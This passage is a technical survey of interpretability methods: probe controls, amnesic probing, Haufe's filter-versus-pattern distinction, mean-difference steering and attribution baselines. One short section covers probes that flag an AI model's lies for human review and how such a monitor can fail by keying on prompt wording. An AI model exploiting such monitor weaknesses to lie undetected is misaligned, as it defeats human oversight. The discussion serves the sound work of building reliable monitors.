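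Control labels are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to parts of speech, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a model's written step-by-step reasoning. The 2026 paper uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from this reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position, much as a brain decoder can exploit trial order. To check for this, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

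None of these controls tests whether a model uses the information. A perfectly selective probe could still decode something that has no effect on the output.

### Tense where tense doesn't matter

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could find a property that a model had no use for. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks trained only on the 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so the difference between past and present could not help them with the task. Other networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

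A probe then had to distinguish past from present, where guessing gives 50%. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after the network was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and the object. Memorising words can't explain this accuracy, since the probe was tested on different verbs and nouns from those it was trained on.

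Much of the information was already in the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. This was still above chance, and accuracy still hardly depended on whether the training had included both tenses.

In a simpler experiment, a network only had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The network solved its task perfectly, yet a separate classifier could use its activations to tell with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a "c". Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

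The experiments used small networks of an older kind and show only that a model can encode information it doesn't need. Researchers have to intervene on a trained model to find out whether it relies on a property.

### Making BERT forget grammar

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations of BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They began with a linear probe for the property. If its weights form a single direction *w*, one can delete that direction from an activation vector *a* by computing

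*a′* = *a* − (*w* · *a* / *w* · *w*) *w*.

Now *w* · *a′* = 0, so this probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. A new probe may still separate them using other directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

When the input included the word BERT had to predict, its accuracy was 94% before any removal. The last two columns of the table give its accuracy afterwards.

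| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
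| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about parts of speech harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. The start of a phrase could be decoded with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did no harm, so the step from the last layer to the predicted word did not use it. Removing phrase boundaries from middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words, so the model may use them earlier.

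Elazar and colleagues also conclude that a probe's accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, based on a rank correlation of about 0.09. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be significant, so this is weak evidence, and the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence.

The claim that grammatical relations are important is also doubtful. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, and random deletion was almost as destructive. For hidden words, both kinds of deletion reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. By the study's own rule, an equal drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

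### Removing too little and too much

Removal is unreliable partly because the property may survive it. Elazar and colleagues deleted only what a linear probe could find, and later layers can recover some of the rest. When they removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers while the words were visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

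Ravichander and colleagues got a similar result with another method. They trained their network to hide the letter "c" from a classifier trained to detect it. In one run, that classifier's accuracy fell to 47.8%, no better than guessing. But a new classifier could still detect the letter with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 90.3% when the network hadn't been trained to hide it. No setting they tried suppressed the letter. If a model performs as well after such training as it did before, the property may still be there.

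Removal can also delete too much. A probe uses whatever helps it to predict a label. If the subject of a sentence usually comes near the beginning, a probe for grammatical relations will partly rely on word position. Deleting the probe's directions then also deletes information about position, and that loss may make the model worse. To test for such damage, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Its accuracy recovered completely for broad parts of speech but rose only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the latter had destroyed other information as well.

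Even a precise removal would affect the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues mention that suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head, so the measured effect depends on how the other components respond as well as on what the head normally does.

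### Probes for truth and lies

To test whether Qwen2-7B uses their truthfulness direction, Cho and colleagues added it to the model's activations instead of removing it, and the error rate changed. If the result holds on new questions, it is better evidence than a high AUROC that the direction affects the model's answers. But it only shows that the model responds when someone adds the direction. Testing whether its ordinary answers depend on the direction requires removing it.

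A probe that only flags lies for human review can rely on information that the model does not use to lie, but that information may be missing in a new setting. For example, the probe might detect the wording of an instruction to lie, which will be absent when a model lies unprompted.

Görgen and colleagues' remedy would help here. Researchers could train the same classifier on only the wording or length of the prompts, using the same training and test split. If this classifier separates lies from honest answers almost as well as the probe does, the experiment gives little reason to trust the probe elsewhere.

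### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | In neuroscience | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | A downstream area could compute a weighted sum | Linear probes memorise less, according to Hewitt and Liang |
| Control analysis | Same labels, but other data in place of brain activity (Görgen and colleagues) | Same activations, but random labels (Hewitt and Liang) |
| Removal | Lesions and temporary silencing of brain regions | Deletion of the directions a probe finds (Elazar and colleagues) |
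| Link to behaviour | Does the decodable information predict people's choices? (Grootswagers and colleagues) | Does removal change the model's output? (Elazar and colleagues) |

The two control analyses look alike but detect different errors. Görgen and colleagues' analysis can reveal a confound such as reaction time, and Hewitt and Liang's can reveal a probe that memorises. A sentiment probe that relies on the length of reviews could easily pass Hewitt and Liang's test, which uses random labels, because those labels are unrelated to length. Probing therefore still needs Görgen and colleagues' analysis.

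Interventions are the one remedy where interpretability has a clear advantage over neuroscience. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists have long combined decoding with causal experiments, but usually can't manipulate a brain as precisely as a network. Even a precise intervention may not show where a model uses information, though. Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer may harm a model that doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later.

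### Neuroscience arrives after the controls

The remedies in the three main probing studies appear not to come from neuroscience, since none of the studies cites a neuroscience paper. The closest precedent that Hewitt and Liang cite for random labels is a 2017 study of networks that memorise noise, which Adebayo and colleagues also credited for their shuffled labels. Elazar and colleagues compare their method to ablation tests and take the idea of a counterfactual question from a book by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie.

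As far as the references show, interpretability researchers therefore rediscovered both removal and the distinction between information that is present and information that is used. Control labels count as a rediscovery only loosely, because the neuroscientists' version works differently and is only a year older.

Hewitt made the connection explicit in a 2021 paper with Ivanova and Zaslavsky. The paper cites Ritchie and colleagues alongside Hewitt and Liang, as well as the studies by Ravichander's and Elazar's groups. It also brings in encoders, which the probing studies had mostly lacked. An encoder predicts activations from a property, which shows how much of the variation in those activations the property explains. A property can be decodable with 99% accuracy and still explain only 1% of that variation.

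In 2026 Hu and colleagues again drew the parallel between brains and networks. They distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses, citing Ritchie and Grootswagers for brains and Ravichander and Elazar for networks. In that passage they don't mention Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, who had connected the same two literatures five years earlier.

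## Why a decoder's weights do not show where the signal is

A linear decoder has one weight for every voxel or unit, but the weights are not a map of where the signal is. If a sentiment probe gives a unit a large weight, that does not show that the unit represents sentiment. Neuroimagers often read decoder weights as such a map and drew conclusions about the brain from them.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) showed that maps of a decoder's weights can mislead even when the decoder is as good as it can be. A unit with no signal can get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in other units. The paper won *NeuroImage*'s best-paper award for 2014, so the warning was hardly obscure.

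### Two units that share their noise

Suppose unit 1 of a language model is more active on positive film reviews than on negative ones, and also more active on long reviews than on short ones. Unit 2 responds only to length. Positive and negative reviews are equally long on average, so only unit 1 differs between the two classes. Call the average difference 1:

Δμ = (1, 0).

Within each class, both units have a variance of 1, and their values have a correlation of 0.9 because length affects both. For a sentiment probe, this shared variation is noise.

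If the values follow a normal curve, a probe that uses only unit 1 classifies 69% of reviews correctly. It mostly goes wrong on long negative reviews and short positive ones. Unit 2 is a good guide to length, so a probe can correct for length by subtracting most of unit 2 from unit 1. The best weights are

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Here *w* comes to (1, −0.9). The subtraction leaves the class difference at 1 but cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.19, and accuracy rises to 87%.

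Unit 2 now has almost as large a weight as unit 1, although nobody could tell a positive review from a negative one by looking at unit 2 alone. Someone who assumed that the weights show where the signal is would conclude that unit 2 responds to negative sentiment.

A unit can also differ between the classes and still get zero weight. Suppose unit 2 is on average 0.9 higher for positive reviews, so that Δμ = (1, 0.9). The best weights are then (1, 0). Unit 2 differs nearly as much as unit 1, but it gets no weight because it adds no information to what unit 1 provides.

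Testing on held-out reviews doesn't reveal either error, because these weights are also the best ones for classifying new reviews. More data would only make the estimate of −0.9 more precise. How misleading the weight map is depends on the noise. In the first example, the weight of unit 2 is the negative of the noise correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 would produce a weight of only −0.1. If the noise in different units were uncorrelated, a unit without signal would get a weight of zero.

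### From the filter to the pattern

The weight vector is a filter, because it extracts the signal from the activations. The pattern is the direction along which the signal changes the activations. The remedy of Haufe and colleagues is to convert one into the other:

pattern = covariance × weights.

For the two units, this gives

Σ*w* = (1 − 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0),

which points in the same direction as (1, 0). Unit 2 has dropped out. (The general formula uses the covariance of all the activations, including the difference between the classes. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the result is (0.44, 0), which again has the same direction.)

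| Class difference | Correlation of the noise | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | (1, −0.9) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In every row the pattern equals the class difference, and with two classes this is always so. To find the pattern directly, one predicts each unit's activation *a* from the label *t*, which is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The slope of that regression is cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*). If a share π of the reviews is positive, then

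cov(*a*, *t*) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀) and var(*t*) = π(1 − π),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the unit's average activations on positive and negative reviews. The slope is therefore μ₁ − μ₀. A researcher can get the pattern by subtracting one average from the other, without training a probe.

Whether someone needs the pattern or the filter depends on the purpose. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* gives the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs the pattern to know where a function originates. For a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, the filter is the right choice because only accuracy in reading those signals matters.

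Confusing the filter with the pattern does the most damage when someone uses the direction to change activations. Suppose the later layers of the model score the word "great" as unit 1 plus twice unit 2. Adding the pattern (1, 0) to the activations raises that score by 1. Adding the filter (1, −0.9) changes it by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so a change meant to make the model more positive makes "great" less likely.

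Removing information has a similar problem. If a researcher deletes the filter direction from the two units, their averages still differ between the classes, and a new probe can classify 60% of reviews correctly. Deleting the pattern leaves only unit 2, and then no probe can do better than chance. This may be one reason Elazar and colleagues had to delete their probes' directions so many times.

### The route through Berlin

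A small group of researchers brought the pattern to artificial networks. Five of the seven people who wrote Haufe's paper listed an address at the Technical University of Berlin. One of them, Sven Dähne, also co-wrote a 2017 paper with Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others that introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods for explaining a network's predictions.

*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) explains the reasoning behind PatternAttribution, which treats each input as the sum of a signal and a distractor. A well-trained linear model's weights must cancel the distractor. If the signal is (0.5, 0) and the distractor is (0.1, 0.1), the weights (1, −1) map their sum to 0.5. If the distractor changed direction, the weights would have to change too, even if the signal stayed the same. Attribution methods that follow the weights therefore give credit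 to the input's second component, which contains only the distractor.

PatternAttribution multiplies the weights of each layer by a pattern, which it computes from the covariance between the layer's inputs and its output. For a linear output *w* · *x*, that covariance is the covariance matrix of the inputs times *w*. This is Haufe's formula up to a scaling factor, except that PatternAttribution calculates it only from inputs that activate the unit. The similar formula, like the shared author, suggests that the remedy came from Haufe's work.

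The second input does affect the network's output, and ablating it would make the predictions worse, so an explanation of the network's computation should include it. PatternAttribution instead shows where in the input the predictive signal is. A reader who treats its map as a list of the inputs the network uses will miss those that cancel noise.

The problem next appeared in concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that stand for a concept a person can name. Researchers usually take these vectors from the weights of a linear classifier, so they are filters. Been Kim, who led the work that introduced them, also co-authored the PatternNet paper, but the work on concept vectors did not use that paper's remedy.

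Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replaced these filters with patterns. They cite Haufe's paper for the distinction and the formula, and say they follow PatternNet's approach. None of the eight researchers had worked on either earlier paper, but three listed an address at the Technical University of Berlin. Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, two of the eight, had also worked with Dähne and Kindermans on a software package for explaining networks, published in 2019.

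To test the patterns, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true direction they knew, so they put the concepts into the images. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. In a third dataset, of artificial birds, each species had one defining part, such as a wing or a beak. They could then measure each concept's direction by comparing the activations for an image with and without it.

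In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and for all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the filter did. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts. Rescaling the activations beforehand brought the filter closer to the true direction, but the pattern was always closer.

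A two-dimensional simulation shows why normalising the features isn't enough. Multiplying the signal axis by 1,000 shrinks the filter's weight on that axis in proportion, so the filter turns away from the signal. Normalising corrects this, but it doesn't correct the turn caused by noise that is correlated between the two axes.

The comparison favours the pattern somewhat, because its true direction is the change in activations when an image gains the concept, and a difference between averages estimates much the same thing. The more informative result is that filters moved away from this direction in ordinary image classifiers, so the problem is not limited to the two-unit example.

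Interpretability researchers were already using concept vectors when they borrowed this remedy and cited its sources. It is the best-documented borrowing so far.

### Mean differences in language models

Researchers working on language models came to the same direction while trying to steer them. Steering changes what a model writes by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In 2023 Kenneth Li's group wanted models to answer more truthfully, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how models represent true and false statements. Both compared the weights of a trained probe with the difference between the class averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that both found this difference can steer better than the probe's weights.

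The mean difference has since become common. Contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, uses it, as does Andy Arditi's 2024 work on a direction that makes chatbots refuse requests.

Haufe's result explains why steering a model along a probe's direction can work poorly, but it is uncertain whether these researchers had it in mind. Subtracting one average from another is about the simplest way to compare two sets of activations, so its use is not evidence of where the method came from. Marks and Tegmark also used a mean difference adjusted by the covariance as a probe, so they had both the filter and the pattern under other names. Sadeghi and Becker cite Haufe for the formula and the two language-model studies for the steering results, without suggesting that one led to the other. The researchers seem more likely to have rediscovered the idea than to have borrowed it, though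 the evidence is thin.

### The pattern of 150 probes

In 2026 several papers joined the two routes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether a patched-in activation will lead to the right answer. An appendix compares the weights and patterns of 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, and cites Haufe for the distinction.

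| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is close to the exact match that the algebra requires for the ideal weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. It could deviate because these probes were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. In the second row, cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees, so the weights point far from the direction in which the classes differ. The weights also change more when the probe is trained on different questions.

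The gap is sometimes narrower. In the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, the weights and the mean difference were nearly the same, probably because the reviews were built from a template and so had little correlated noise for a probe to cancel.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, cite Haufe and Pahde alongside the language-model work. Fel and Kowal's team wanted to train networks not to rely on an unwanted concept, such as the background in photographs of birds. This required the direction along which activations change with the concept, and in the bird experiments the mean difference worked better than the probes they tried.

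### Between the probe and the mean difference

Earlier studies had compared only the two ends, a probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions in between:

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, this is the ideal filter. As λ grows, the covariance matters less, and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-unit example, where Δμ is again (1, 0), the weights change as follows:

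| λ | Direction | Accuracy as a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 87% |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 79% |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 71% |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 69% |

The example assumes the covariance is known, so the smallest λ makes the best probe. In a real model, researchers have to estimate thousands of variances and millions of covariances from a few thousand texts, and a somewhat larger λ makes the probe less sensitive to errors in those estimates.

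Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three chat models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how well each direction detected its concept in new texts and how strongly it steered the model. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering also changes unrelated predictions more, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

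In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a λ close to the average variance of a unit, which is 1 in the two-unit example. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions had a λ at least ten times the average variance. For truthfulness, the direction with λ at the average variance moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

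A simple calculation accounts for most of this. It assumes that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of a push along them has no effect. They also disturb unrelated text somewhat less, which allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but that is not enough to make up for the loss. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations.

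The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The remaining combination was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference barely steered the model.

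The mean difference is not necessarily the best steering direction. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose a direction between the two ends using one set of reviews and tested it on another, where it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe read the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an added phrase. When both used the same short prompts, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

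For truthfulness, intermediate directions had a clear advantage at some layers and none at others. They also did better in two models when the researchers rotated the activations instead of adding to them, but that method allowed the intermediate directions a larger intervention on the test questions. A researcher who wants the strongest steering direction therefore has to search for it in each model and layer. The more stable finding is that the best probe's direction is usually not the strongest one for steering.

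The filter and the pattern also need different rules for moving to another model. Suppose a matrix M translates the activations of model A into those of model B. A mean difference used for steering is a displacement between activations, so M translates it too. A probe turns activations into a score, so using it on B requires translating B's activations back into A's with a reverse matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of that matrix. With these rules, translated probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and translated mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The mean difference lost more in 11 of 12 cases, though the matrices fitted the test texts poorly, which may have caused part of the loss.

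### What else differs between the classes

The mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, whether or not it belongs to the concept. In the second row of the first table, the class difference is (1, 0.9). Unit 2 might respond to sentiment, or it might respond only to length, as before, in a dataset where positive reviews are longer. The averages and the covariance are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish sentiment from length. The pattern gives unit 2 a value of 0.9 either way, and steering with it in the second case would also shift the model's representation of length.

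This happened with a third concept in Sadeghi and Becker's study, "unknown". They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, six times each, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the answers was correct. The models could say "I don't know", and those refusals made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" class. The mean difference therefore largely separated questions a model would decline from questions it would answer correctly. Steering along it raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers the model gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers it kept repeating. The direction clearly affects whether a model declines to answer, but it is much less clear that it represents a lack of knowledge.

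In Gemma, the mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment also contained a large component that was a real difference in the activations but apparently neither helped to detect the concept nor changed the model's behaviour.

The wording of the prompts can have a similar effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed mean differences for 36 datasets on a chatbot's behaviour, using seven kinds of prompt. Different prompts produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered about equally well overall. This suggests that a mean difference depends partly on the prompts and isn't simply the direction of the behaviour.

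According to Fel and colleagues, it does recover the right direction when the activations change along a fixed direction and the researcher controls the other factors. One way to control them is to use pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" in an otherwise identical film review keeps the topic and length constant, whereas collecting positive and negative reviews from a website doesn't.

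Even then, the pattern only describes how activations vary with the concept, not whether later layers use that variation. Neuroimagers also treated causation separately. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) set out rules for the causal conclusions that each kind of model allows.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives an example of a difference in activations that is stable across training runs but does not improve accuracy when used to steer the model. Each question's direction was the average activation that had led to the right answer, minus half the average of those that had not. Rotating LLaMA's activations towards these directions raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%, although building them required knowing the right answers. Rotating towards the average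 of the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, even though the mean difference for a task barely changed from one training run to another (median cosine 0.99).

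## Attribution scores that depend on the baseline

Attribution scores depend on a comparison, often with something the researcher has to invent, whereas a steering direction built from positive and negative reviews compares two kinds of real text. Measuring how much the word "great" contributed to a prediction requires knowing what the model would have predicted without it. A network can't process an input with a gap in it, so the researcher has to put a baseline in the word's place. Changing the baseline can greatly change the word's score, even when the method and the review stay the same.

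### How integrated gradients divide a prediction

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues showed why this can fail, using a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A gradient-based attribution score for x is therefore zero, even though the output would drop to 0 if x dropped to 0. Researchers call such a gradient saturated.

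Integrated gradients avoid this by moving in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and collecting the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A feature's score is its difference from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Using 20 to 300 points along the path is usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

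The baseline affects both the distance each input moves and the gradients along the way. For example, a network that multiplies its two inputs, F = x₁x₂, has a gradient of x₂ for x₁ and a gradient of x₁ for x₂. If the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so each gradient averages 1/2 and each input has an attribution of 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ stays at 1, so its attribution is 0. The gradient for x₂ is then always 1, so x₂ has an attribution of 1.

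| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The scores in every row add up to F(x) − F(x′), as they must. Researchers use this sum to check their calculations, but it can't reveal a badly chosen baseline.

### Zero demand and black pixels

This mathematics comes from cost sharing, where economists had little reason to worry about the baseline because a participant who orders nothing has a demand of zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines a cost-sharing problem as an attribution problem in which the baseline is zero, no demand is negative, and the cost never falls when demand rises.

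They also prove that if a method satisfies two of their axioms, its scores in any attribution problem equal the cost shares in one cost-sharing problem minus those in another. The proof first shifts the features so that the chosen baseline becomes zero. The economists' theorems therefore hold for every baseline, so they give no reason to prefer one.

In an image, a pixel value of zero usually means that the pixel is black, not that it is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended choosing a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, so that the scores account for the whole prediction. They added that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", because someone could construct a misleading image that also produces an output of zero.

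The first condition is weak, since three of the four baselines in the table meet it and they give three different answers. The second doesn't single out one baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted that an image of random noise, like a black one, contains no objects, and mentioned that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Clean edges are a poor reason to trust the scores, because maps can still show them when a network's weights are random. For text they recommended a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

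Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined the choice of baseline in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They point out that a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Even if a network recognised a beetle by its black shell, the shell would get no credit. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. They also tried blurred images, random noise and real training images, each of which makes its own assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing, and they did not find one that was clearly best.

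Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) reported a related problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The network's outputs stayed the same, but several attribution methods gave different scores. For integrated gradients, whether the scores changed depended on the baseline.

Changing an input's units can change its attribution score if the baseline isn't converted too. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for every degree Celsius, and the input is 20°C. With a baseline of 0°C, temperature gets a score of 2. If someone rewrites the model for Fahrenheit and sets the baseline to 0°F, the baseline is now −17.8°C and the score is 3.8. Converting the baseline to 32°F brings the score back to 2. Sundararajan and Najmi make this kind of invariance to units one of their axioms. Integrated gradients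 satisfy it as long as the baseline changes with the units, but not if a researcher always uses zero. This can easily happen with images, because some software subtracts the average colour before passing an image to the network, so zero means average colour instead of black.

### Averaging over many baselines

Other attribution methods need a baseline too. The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each member of a group with the average difference it makes when the members join one at a time in random order. A researcher can apply it to a network by starting at the baseline and switching the inputs to their actual values one by one, which Sundararajan and Najmi call baseline Shapley. For the function x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each input goes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

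When no baseline is compelling, one suggestion is to draw many at random and average the scores. This protects against one strange baseline, but the result now depends on the distribution the baselines are drawn from. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common in the data and nothing else occurs. Each input scores 1/2 with the first baseline and 0 with the second, for an average of 1/4. If the researcher instead draws the two values independently, the baselines also include (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average rises to 3/8. Averaging also hides that the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to opposite conclusions about which input matters.

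Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both run the network on inputs that may never have appeared in its training data. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the photo, while baseline Shapley uses patchworks of real and black pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. The network's behaviour on such images can be arbitrary, but it still contributes to the scores.

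One remedy is to fill in missing features only with values that occur together with the remaining ones. This keeps the inputs realistic but can give credit to features the model doesn't use. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes y² and ignores x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but very rarely both are 5. For the input (5, 5), knowing x is enough to tell that y is 5, so x gets half the credit. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. It ignored seven of its ten features, yet all seven got nonzero scores. Someone checking whether a model uses a patient's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

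### Three baselines on ImageNet

The choice of baseline still makes a large difference in recent work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests three baselines on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the classifier ResNet18. Its measure, DiffID, combines two tests, and higher values are better. One test adds pixels in order of their attribution scores and records how quickly the classifier becomes confident. The other removes pixels in that order and records how quickly confidence falls.

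| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy of the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline image with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. The two other methods follow different paths from the baseline to the photo. The guided version starts with the pixels that have the smallest gradients, and the spectral version, which Kim and colleagues propose, introduces large structures before fine detail.

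The ranking also changes with the baseline. The spectral method ranks first with black and blurred baselines, but the guided method ranks first with the average colour. Kim and colleagues emphasise that their own method varies least across baselines, but in the same table its lead over ordinary integrated gradients falls from 0.189 with a black baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one. Their main comparison used a black baseline for both methods, so much of the reported improvement may come from a baseline that suits integrated gradients badly.

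DiffID can't determine which baseline is right in general. A test that removes pixels has to replace them with something, so it uses a reference value of its own.

### A component that always outputs 5

Researchers face the same choice when they ablate a component inside a network. For example, a component might have an activation of 5 on every input, and a later unit might switch on whenever that activation is above 0.5. Replacing the 5 with zero switches the later unit off on every input, so the component looks vital. But the component looks irrelevant if the researcher replaces the 5 with the component's average activation, because the average is also 5 and nothing changes.

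Both results are correct. The component carries no information about the input, but the rest of the network depends on its value, as it would on any fixed constant. Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on the value itself, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the value varies.

For some components, zero ablation does much less damage than mean ablation. One example is a component that behaves like a typical latent of a sparse autoencoder, with an activation of 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Its mean activation is 1, so mean ablation turns the later unit on for every input, including the 90% for which it should be off.

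Two other methods avoid choosing zero or the mean in advance. Resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly chosen input, and optimal ablation uses the constant found to change the model's output least. The table gives the share of inputs on which the later unit ends up in the wrong state.

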